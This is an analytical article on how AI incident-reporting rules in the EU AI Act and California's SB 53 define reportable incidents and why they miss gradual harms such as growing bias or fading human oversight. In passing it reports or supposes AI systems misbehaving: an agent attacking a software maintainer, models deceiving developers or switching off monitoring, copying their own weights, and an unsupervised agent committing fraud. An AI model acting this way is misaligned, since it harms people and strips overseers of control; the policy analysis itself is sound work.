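# Incident-reporting triggers in AI law and the gradual failures they miss

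## What is an incident trigger, and when is a failure gradual?

Incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong. Nuclear power, finance and public health have had such duties for decades, and legislators have begun to place them on companies that build or supply artificial intelligence. The European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024, a general law on AI, and California in SB 53, a 2025 statute that applies only to developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. As in the older industries, the purpose of a report is to give investigators a chance to find the cause and the authority a chance to act before the failure recurs.

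Each AI incident-reporting law contains an incident trigger, the legal test that separates what a company must report to the authority from what it may keep in its own files. The EU's trigger is the "serious incident", and California's is the "critical safety incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law defines the plain word "incident". The duty to report therefore depends heavily on the wording of the trigger, and a harm that never meets it creates no such duty, however large the harm becomes.

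### Five tests in one

A typical trigger has five tests: an event occurred, it led to a harm on the statute's list, an AI system caused it, an identifiable company has the duty to report it, and that company has learned of it, which starts the reporting deadline. A case that fails any one of these tests goes unreported.

The requirement of an event is probably the hardest to pin down. Some definitions are broad. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many policy standards, includes "an event, circumstance or series of events". Others are narrower, and one public repository of AI incidents accepts only "a sudden known or unknown event". Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The answer affects every later step because the law measures harm per incident. If one large harm is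 counted as a thousand incidents, each may fall below the reporting threshold.

Legislators have defined the listed harm in both words and numbers. The EU's list includes "serious harm to a person's health", while California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One part of California's trigger, on models that deceive their own developer, requires no harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built an eight-step scheme for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, tested it on ten cases, and compared it with existing laws. They criticise the EU's wording because it gives developers no measurable level at which harm to health becomes "serious", and California's figures because, though measurable, they exclude a wide range of real but moderate harm.

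If AI did not contribute to the harm, the rest of the test does not apply. In one of the ten cases, OpenAI had allegedly not alerted the authorities before a school shooting, although its systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations. Gomez and colleagues excluded the case because the AI system was a possible means of detection and not part of the cause. That distinction is defensible for a single event. But when harm builds up over thousands of conversations, the usual question of whether it would have happened without the AI cannot be answered for any one conversation.

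Someone also has to send the report. In another of the ten cases, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the agent's operator or the model it ran on. Even when the company is known, it may know only part of what happened. The developer can observe its model giving dangerous help, but the injury happens elsewhere, and the people who witness it never saw the conversation.

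Reporting deadlines run from two to fifteen days in the EU and from 24 hours to fifteen days in California, depending on the case. Such deadlines have to be counted from a specific moment. If the evidence is a figure that gets slightly worse each month, a company can truthfully say on any given day that it has discovered nothing new.

### Loss of control, near misses and slower trouble

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook that accompanies the AI Act, defines it almost identically. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes both definitions and sorts the related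 literature using two distinctions. Loss of control is active when an AI system works to undermine its overseers and passive when people stop overseeing it in any meaningful way. It can also be decisive, meaning quick and overt, or accumulative, meaning that small weaknesses build up until control fails.

These definitions describe a condition that can come about overnight or over ten years. The writers whom Barrett and colleagues survey also disagree on whether losing control is itself a harm or only a dangerous situation that may lead to one. This affects what companies must report. If the statute lists only deaths, injuries and damage, a company that has lost control of a system doesn't have to report the loss of control until it causes one of these.

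A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but a criminal with the same access could have done a lot of harm. A near miss is still an event with a date and a place, so a legislator can cover it just by dropping the requirement that harm has already happened.

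A standing condition, as Gomez and colleagues use the term, is continuing low-level harm across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident to pick out. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around half a million people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. An event-based trigger that counted this as an incident would fire permanently and be useless as an alarm, but one that didn't would leave these people out of incident reporting. Public incident databases do little to fill the gap because they draw mostly on news stories and, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones.

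A gradual failure is a harmful change that builds up through many small steps, none serious enough to count as an incident. A standing condition need not change, but a gradual failure gets worse over time. Half a million distressed users each week is a standing condition. If that number climbs month by month, it is also a gradual failure. The idea is older than AI. *Drifting into failure* (2014), a paper on accident theory, describes an "incubation period" in which risk rises slowly and mostly unrecognised while norms shift and safety margins shrink.

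Disaster research has long separated sudden-onset hazards, such as earthquakes, from slow-onset ones, such as drought. The United Nations glossary, UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, defines a slow-onset disaster as "one that emerges gradually over time" and a sudden-onset disaster as one "triggered by a hazardous event that emerges quickly or unexpectedly". Emergency rules that depend on a declared event work badly for slow-onset disasters. US federal disaster aid usually follows a presidential declaration and covers damage within a defined "incident period". The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change, Slow-Onset Disasters, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2024) notes that one flood in a recurring series may miss the damage threshold even if the series as a whole would arguably justify help. Extreme heat killed about 2,300 people in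 the United States in 2023, yet Verchick's *Killer Heat* (2026) recounts that no president has ever declared a major disaster because of it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) explained that its precedent is to evaluate "discrete events and impacts, not seasonal or general atmospheric conditions". Heat is an imperfect example, because the Californian heatwave that prompted this explanation lasted ten days and had a death toll, and FEMA also judged the damage too small and attributed it to wildfires. Drought is a clearer example. In a discussion paper, OCHA (2011), the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, complained that the international community repeatedly waits for the acute phase of a slow emergency and then uses tools made for sudden disasters.

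### Event triggers and trend triggers

Suppose a law sets a severity threshold, T. An event trigger fires if any single event has a severity of at least T. The number of events, their order and their spacing in time don't matter. So n events can have a total severity of anything below n × T without one report, and because the rule doesn't limit n, the unreported total can grow without limit.

A trend trigger fires if some function of the whole series of observations, f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ), crosses a limit. The function might be a running total, a rate per million users, or the ratio of this month's level to a baseline (the normal level). The observations can be the severities of events or any other regularly measured quantity.

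In an invented series, T is 10. The trend trigger fires when a month's total reaches three times the first month's total.

| Month | Events | Severity of each | Total for the month | Event trigger | Trend trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 | no | no |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 30 | no | no |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 60 | no | fires |
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 90 | no | fires |
| 5 | 40 | 3 | 120 | no | fires |
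| 6 | 50 | 4 | 200 | no | fires |

The monthly total grows tenfold. Over the half-year there are 165 events with a combined severity of 520, which is 52 times the threshold, but no single event reaches half the threshold. If the second month instead had nine events of severity 2 and one of severity 12, its total would still be 30, but the event trigger would fire and the trend trigger would not. A legislator who replaced one trigger with the other would therefore only change which failures are missed.

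Engineers know this contrast from quality control. NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, shows years of measurements of a reference kilogram on two charts. One chart compares each measurement with fixed limits. Only a few points fall outside them, and a small, lasting shift after 1985 is apparent only from the whole plot. The other chart compares a weighted average of past and present measurements with correspondingly narrower limits, and the average falls outside them repeatedly from 1986 on. The course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* attribute the faster detection to the chart's use of all earlier data as well as the newest point.

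Incidents are harder to measure than kilograms, however. Mengesha and colleagues explain that raw incident counts combine how readily people report, how widely the systems are used, and how much harm each use does. The tenfold rise in the table could mean that the systems became more dangerous, but it could equally mean that ten times as many people were using them or that journalists had started to pay attention. An event trigger largely avoids this problem because each event is assessed on its own. A trend trigger depends on having a reliable baseline and measure of use.

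### Small events, many events and no events

People who say that a trigger "misses" something may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

A sudden event may be too small to trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but stays below both of California's thresholds for a catastrophe. Such a breach has a date, a cause and probably a responsible company, and lacks only the required severity. A lower T would catch it, but would also mean more reports to write and read.

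A failure can also consist of many small, related events. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 sexualised images of real people per hour without those people's consent. The users were not acting together, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale. If the reporting threshold were low enough to catch a single image, the company would have to file thousands of reports an hour. Aggregation, which means assessing related small incidents as one, can help. EU rules already require financial firms to do this for IT incidents that share a root cause. But aggregation needs a rule for combining different kinds of harm. On a scale whose levels are defined by fixed quantities, the Grok case reached level 3 in several categories of harm at once but did not exceed it in any of them.

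In the remaining situation, there are no events to add up. Suppose that an AI system proposes treatments in a group of hospitals, and that doctors review 60% of its proposals in the first year, 30% in the second and 5% in the fourth. So far no patient has been harmed. Every s is zero, so neither a lower threshold nor aggregation makes any difference. The change is in a level, the share of proposals that doctors review, and a rule can use that level only if somebody measures it. This would be passive loss of control on a small scale. Its largest version is what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses influence step by step as it comes to depend on AI. INEE's *Slow-onset disaster*, a glossary entry for aid workers, makes a similar distinction for natural hazards between incremental change over many years and recurring events that grow more frequent or more intense.

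A slow change may end in an event. If one of the unreviewed proposals kills a patient, the trigger fires, and the hospitals' supplier has a few days to report a death whose causes go back four years. But if the proposals make care slightly worse for everyone, and nobody can trace a particular death to the system, the trigger may never fire.

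## What does the EU AI Act require companies to report?

The EU AI Act imposes separate incident-reporting duties on two groups of companies. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and put their own name on it. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

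Both duties use the term "serious incident". So far only the duty for general-purpose models has had much practical effect, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems.

### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an AI system's malfunction or other incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change this definition. Most of the terms in it are undefined, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) and others have criticised. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes an interpretation, but only for high-risk systems.

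The first kind of harm is death or serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission would count a stay in hospital, temporary loss of a bodily function, chronic disease, and mental illness that keeps someone from functioning day to day as serious harm to health. An illness that takes months to develop can therefore count.

The next trigger is "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, such as power or water supply. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include records that nobody can restore and a substation that would take years to replace. A three-day blackout followed by full recovery would probably not qualify. If a grid company's engineers slowly forgot how to run the network without AI, that would probably not qualify either, because the power would have stayed on.

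The clause on fundamental rights covers breaches of obligations under EU law meant to protect those rights. It is the only one of the four clauses without the word "serious", and it matters most for slow harm.

The last clause covers serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission suggests that property damage should count as serious if it makes the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of its purchase price. For the environment, it borrows a test from EU criminal law that starts from the "baseline condition" of the affected place and considers how long the damage will last. This test would suit slow pollution well, but the draft doesn't mention a baseline anywhere else.

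Providers of many high-risk systems have to report only part of this list. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules already require reports of deaths and injuries. The same restriction applies to Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and the Commission expects this to cover much of the energy, water and banking sectors. The hospital system described earlier, whose proposals doctors gradually stop reviewing, might well be a medical device. Its provider would then report a patient's death under the device rules, not the AI Act.

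### How quickly a provider must report

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident "immediately" once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, a suspected link is enough. The provider must in any case report within two days for infrastructure incidents and for a "widespread infringement" (roughly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several EU countries), ten days for a death and fifteen days for everything else. These limits run from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer) becomes aware of the incident.

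The provider sends the report to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. The initial report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes without first telling the authority. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

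A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the European Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer.

### General-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, and a model is not by itself a system, so the Act doesn't define the term for models. The Commission acknowledges this gap and refers providers to its separate guidelines on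 general-purpose models and to the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance.

Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter supplies the detail. Companies look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and they make it easier for users and for businesses that build on their models to report problems. For each serious incident they record:

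- its start and end dates, or the best approximation
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events, and the model's part in it
- what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do
- an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed
- related patterns from the company's own monitoring, such as data on near misses

Most of this information goes in the initial report, but the root-cause analysis and the patterns can follow later. The company sends an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of that date. If several similar serious incidents occur within the reporting period, the company may cover them in one set of reports.

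The initial deadlines closely follow those for high-risk systems, with one addition.

| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | no separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's weights | no separate deadline | 5 days |
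| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity row covers one form of sudden loss of control, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's reach. Nothing in the table covers gradual loss of control. The record of near misses comes closest, and it could be valuable because a trend trigger would use evidence such as a rising number of near misses. But the company includes this record only when it is already reporting a serious incident and the pattern seems connected to that incident, so a series of near misses that has not yet ended in harm creates no duty to report under Commitment 9.

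The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, explains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This lowers the legal risk of reporting while the facts are still uncertain.

### What applies at the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

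For high-risk systems, the reporting duty in Article 73 still appears to start on 2 August 2026. The official text, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not list it among the provisions that move. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the article also still gives the August 2026 date. Law firms' summaries, such as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describe the delay more broadly, with the high-risk obligations as a whole moving to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

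Read literally, Article 73 is already in force. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the Article 6 rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The most natural conclusion is that the duty exists but binds nobody until the new dates. The rest of the Omnibus makes it hard to argue that the category is already clear enough for Article 73 to operate alone. Under the amended Article 111, the Act reaches high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If Article 73 already applied, providers of systems without such changes would have to report incidents now but could stop in December 2027, which would be strange.

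Under that exemption, a private company that buys a high-risk system in 2027 and never has it redesigned could use it indefinitely without Article 73 applying to the system's provider. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are redesigned.

The Omnibus also changed who receives the reports. Once the high-risk rules apply, some providers will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model and providers of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Future of Life Institute's text excludes several areas, including regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The AI Office will then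 see reports about both a model and some of the products built on it, which could help it recognise a common cause. For now, it receives only the reports on general-purpose models. Article 73 no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and the accompanying notice, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. A Council of the EU document containing the Omnibus proposal still listed the guidance as under preparation, and it is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final text. The draft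 is good evidence of how the Commission understands the law, but it does not bind companies or courts.

### Wording that might reach slow harm

The phrase "directly or indirectly" could help capture slow harm, which often passes through human decisions. It allows for intermediate steps between an incident and a harm, but there must still be an incident that leads to a listed harm. The European Commission gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image, after which a doctor chooses the wrong treatment. The system has indirectly caused the injury, so the provider must report it.

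The chain also has to pass a causation test. In the Commission's draft, an incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This is difficult to show when a system makes a common harm slightly more common. Suppose that missed cancers rise from 10 to 12 per thousand patients after a hospital adopts an AI system. Two of the twelve are due to the system, but nobody can tell which two, so the chance that the system caused any one patient's missed cancer is 2 in 12, or about 17%. More generally, if the rate rises from r₀ to r₁ and nothing else distinguishes the patients, the chance is (r₁ − r₀)/r₁, which exceeds one half only when the rate more than doubles. Article 73 uses the phrase "reasonable likelihood", which might mean less than one half. A bold authority could also argue that the statistics prove harm to somebody even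 if they cannot identify the person, although the words "in its concrete form" weigh against both readings.

The Commission's draft would also exclude incidents that result from unexpected use or "unexpected errors by the system-users". If doctors gradually stop checking a system's proposals, the provider can call this a user error. But people are well known to over-rely on automation, so the error is arguably foreseeable. The draft does not settle whether such errors count as unexpected.

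The draft comes closest to describing a trend when it discusses accuracy. The Commission lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions, and it would treat a system as malfunctioning if it no longer achieves the performance stated in its technical documentation. The stated performance works like a tolerance, a limit set in advance on how far a measured level may go. If a provider states 92% accuracy and the real figure falls from 95% by half a percentage point a month, the system reaches the limit in month six and malfunctions in month seven, although no single month's drop was remarkable. But the provider chooses the stated figure, and a cautious provider will set it low. More importantly, a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms.

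The fundamental-rights clause goes further because an infringement can be a practice instead of an event. The European Commission's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods, and a system that manages power shortages by systematically cutting off poorer areas. Each of these could develop slowly, and none requires identifying a particular victim, so the clause comes close to counting harms in aggregate.

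The Commission then narrows the clause. It argues that the clause must exclude minor breaches, even though it lacks the word "serious", because Article 73 covers only serious incidents. It would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's bill of rights. This filter is sensible, since authorities could otherwise receive large numbers of reports that they need not act on. Yet the draft gives no figure for "large scale", and it uses a single refused loan to illustrate indirect harm. A provider whose system violates the rights of a few more people each month cannot tell from the draft when to report.

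Gradual loss of control fits the clause less well than discrimination does. The Charter gives people no right to have a human in charge of AI systems. One could argue that the AI Act's own rules on human oversight are obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", since that is one of their stated purposes. A hospital that let oversight lapse would then have infringed them, and the lapse itself would be a listed harm. But this argument is weak because the Commission insists on large-scale interference with Charter rights. The lapse would also have to result from an incident or malfunction, and a system that doctors have come to trust may be working perfectly.

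"Widespread infringement" has the broadest wording. The Act defines it, roughly, as conduct contrary to EU law protecting individuals' interests that either harms people in at least two member states besides the one where it originated or takes the same form in at least three. Likely harm is enough. The harm must be to "collective interests", and the European Commission's examples of these are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. If this were a separate trigger, it would cover some harms that are spread over a population and have not yet fully occurred.

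Article 73(3) can be read as requiring companies to report a widespread infringement even if it isn't a serious incident, because it sets a two-day deadline for "a widespread infringement *or*" a serious infrastructure incident. The Commission rejects this reading and holds that a widespread infringement must also be a serious incident. The text supports this view, since the two-day deadline applies to "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 mentions only serious incidents. On the Commission's reading, "widespread infringement", the broadest term, shortens the deadline from as much as fifteen days to two but adds nothing to what companies must report. Even on the broader reading, a widespread infringement requires someone to break EU law, and a society can become dependent on AI without anyone doing so.

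### A hiring system whose bias grows each month

A hypothetical system screens job applications for employers in four EU countries. Each month it assesses 5,000 women and 5,000 men who are equally qualified. At first it passes 40% of each group to the next round. The pass rate for men stays at 40%, but the rate for women falls by half a percentage point every month.

| Month | Pass rate, women | Pass rate, men | Women wrongly rejected that month | Total so far |
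|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 40% | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 37% | 40% | 150 | 525 |
| 12 | 34% | 40% | 300 | 1,950 |
| 24 | 28% | 40% | 600 | 7,500 |

Hiring is on the Annex III list, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the high-risk rules apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027. No duty to report can arise under Article 73 before that date. If the provider put the system on the market before that date, the duty arises only after a significant change in the system's design. Bias that grows because applicants' CVs are changing doesn't involve a design change, so the duty might never begin for an older system.

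Suppose instead that the system goes on sale in 2028. Under EU equality law, rejecting even one woman because of her sex is unlawful, so if the fundamental-rights clause is read literally, there is a serious incident in month 1. Under the European Commission's narrower reading, the provider would not have to report until the interference is significant and on a large scale. Twenty-five women spread over four countries would probably not be enough, and 7,500 almost certainly would. The duty begins somewhere in between, but neither the Act nor the draft gives a figure that identifies the month. For comparison, US regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. This system would fall below that level in month 17, by which time it would have wrongly rejected 3,825 women.

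If an infringement is large enough, the reporting deadline depends on where it occurs. The same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time is a widespread infringement, so the provider would have two days to report it instead of fifteen.

The count of days starts when the provider or, where applicable, an employer becomes aware of the incident. Nobody can detect the bias from individual rejections, because most of the rejected women would have been rejected anyway. Even in month 24, the bias accounts for only one in six rejections of women. Comparing each month with the last doesn't help much either, because with groups of this size, random variation typically moves the gap between men's and women's pass rates by about one percentage point, twice the monthly change caused by the bias. Somebody has to compare the two rates over several months, and the gap would begin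 to stand out around month 4 or 5.

Article 73 does not require anyone to make that comparison. Article 72 separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which may lead them to make it. If neither the provider nor the employers make the comparison, the system can keep rejecting more women each month without the reporting deadline starting.

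## What do California's law and similar laws require companies to report?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires "frontier developers" to report incidents, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Hospitals, employers and software firms that use frontier models or build products on them don't have to report.

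### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models. Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
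2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four reporting triggers in California's law require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of California's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer five days to report such a theft.

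Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable if they cause even a minor physical injury to one person. Financial loss and violations of rights don't count, and psychological harm probably doesn't either. SB 53 would not require anyone to report the 7,500 wrongful rejections of women by the hiring system described earlier, even if that system ran on a frontier model.

Legislators chose this emphasis on harm late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists changes made to answer the bill's opponents. One limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A slightly broader definition remains in the act's whistleblower rules, where it helps determine which employees are protected.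 That definition applies to all foundation models (large general-purpose models, whether or not they reach the frontier threshold) and includes theft of weights that damages only property.

SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear whether the law covers gradual failures. Suppose that the hospital system described earlier runs on a frontier model and that a proposal no doctor reviewed kills a patient. If loss of control includes the passive kind, the model's developer must report the death once it discovers what happened. The developer could argue that the model never escaped anyone's control and that the hospital stopped checking the model's proposals. The law's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its "frontier developer or user", which suggests that users' control matters too. But a model has to do something to evade control, and the hospital's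 model did nothing unusual.

### What "a single incident" leaves out

A catastrophic risk, in SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
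- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Whether a developer must report can therefore depend on how incidents are counted. Suppose an AI agent, running without supervision, defrauds 400,000 people of $3,000 each over a year. The total loss is $1.2 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the list. The developer must report the fraud if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but not if each victim's loss counts as a separate incident.

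SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court could accept either reading. The act directs courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which helps the argument for treating the campaign as one incident. The frauds also share an agent, a method and an operator. The argument becomes much weaker if thousands of unconnected criminals use the same model for similar frauds, because the word "single" must exclude something and unconnected crimes are the most obvious candidate. The model's contribution and the total loss could be the same in both cases.

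The threshold can also exclude serious sudden harm. If terrorists used a model's expert help to make a chemical weapon and killed 50 people, the harm would fall just short of the "more than 50" threshold. The model would not have escaped anyone's control, and nobody would have stolen its weights. On the most natural reading, the developer would have no duty to report the attack as a critical safety incident. The same would be true of ten such attacks, unless a court treated them as a single attack.

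Removing the word "single" would help only with harms that come from the listed conduct. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" describes passive loss of control well, but in SB 53 it matters only when the model is also committing a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. If a company lets a model run its business unsupervised and the model breaks no law, the lack of oversight doesn't count, however widespread it becomes.

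The definition also has several exclusions, and some of them matter more for slow harm than for sudden harm:

- Information doesn't count if it is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion concerns the content of the information. It makes no allowance for a model that brings the same content to a million more people.
- Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count. If a federal agency gradually and lawfully handed its decisions over to AI, any resulting risk would fall outside the definition.
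- Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count unless the model materially contributed to it. Slow harm usually has many causes, so this will often be hard to establish.
- A fall in the value of shares isn't property damage. If heavy reliance on AI slowly weakened a large company, its shareholders' losses would not count towards the $1 billion.

### Deceiving the developer

The deception clause is the only part of the trigger that can apply before anyone is hurt. An incident must meet all five of the clause's elements.

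This trigger applies only if the model uses "deceptive techniques", which SB 53 does not define. Arnold and Llerena argue that deception is hard to establish in an AI agent, especially if deception depends on intent. An agent that breaks a rule may be hiding something from its developer, or it may just be trying to finish its task by any available means. If it openly switches off a monitoring tool and records this in its log, it has undermined the monitoring but perhaps not deceived anyone.

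The deception must target the frontier developer. A model that lies to its users or to another company doesn't meet this requirement, no matter how often it lies.

The model must also deceive the developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A coding model that falsely tells its developer's engineers that a program works has deceived the developer, but usually not for that purpose.

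The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, developers would have a reason not to test their models for deception. But if a model unexpectedly deceives its overseers during a test of its hacking skills, the incident can still count, because the test was arguably designed to elicit something else.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena, who applied the clause to a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, consider this the hardest element to satisfy. An incident with little damage falls far short of 50 deaths, and although greater autonomous skill could make a model's actions more consequential, so could most improvements in AI. They also object that the developer must conclude that risk has increased before it has to report, when incident reports are supposed to help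 the authorities work that out. Their objection is persuasive, since the developer has the evidence and a reason to interpret it mildly.

The word "increased" is the closest SB 53's trigger comes to covering a trend, since it implies a comparison with an earlier level, but the statute provides no baseline. Suppose a model hides something from its monitors in 1 of every 100,000 tasks in January, and the rate doubles every month. By December it is 2,048 in 100,000, or about 2%. The developer could reasonably decide that this rise demonstrates increased risk, but it could also examine each deception separately and find that none was much worse than the one before. SB 53's incident clause does not require it to calculate the rate. The law also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, so growing deception counts only if it makes one very large disaster more likely.

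### What the report contains and who receives it

The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state agency that coordinates disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the 24-hour warning replaces the 15-day report, but the statute can also be read as requiring both.

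The faster deadline does little to help the system prevent harm. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require that harm has already occurred. The word "imminent" also excludes a danger that is growing over several years.

Section 22757.13, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires Cal OES's reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. California doesn't require the root-cause analysis that the EU's Code of Practice does, so Cal OES could receive several reports with a common cause and have no way of knowing. The form also requires a single date, which a gradual failure may not have.

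Members of the public can report incidents too. The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to one confidential portal for developers and the public. The portal also accepts the periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use that large developers must separately submit. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but may choose whether to review the public's. This discretion is a weakness when harm is slow, because the people affected may notice it before the developer does.

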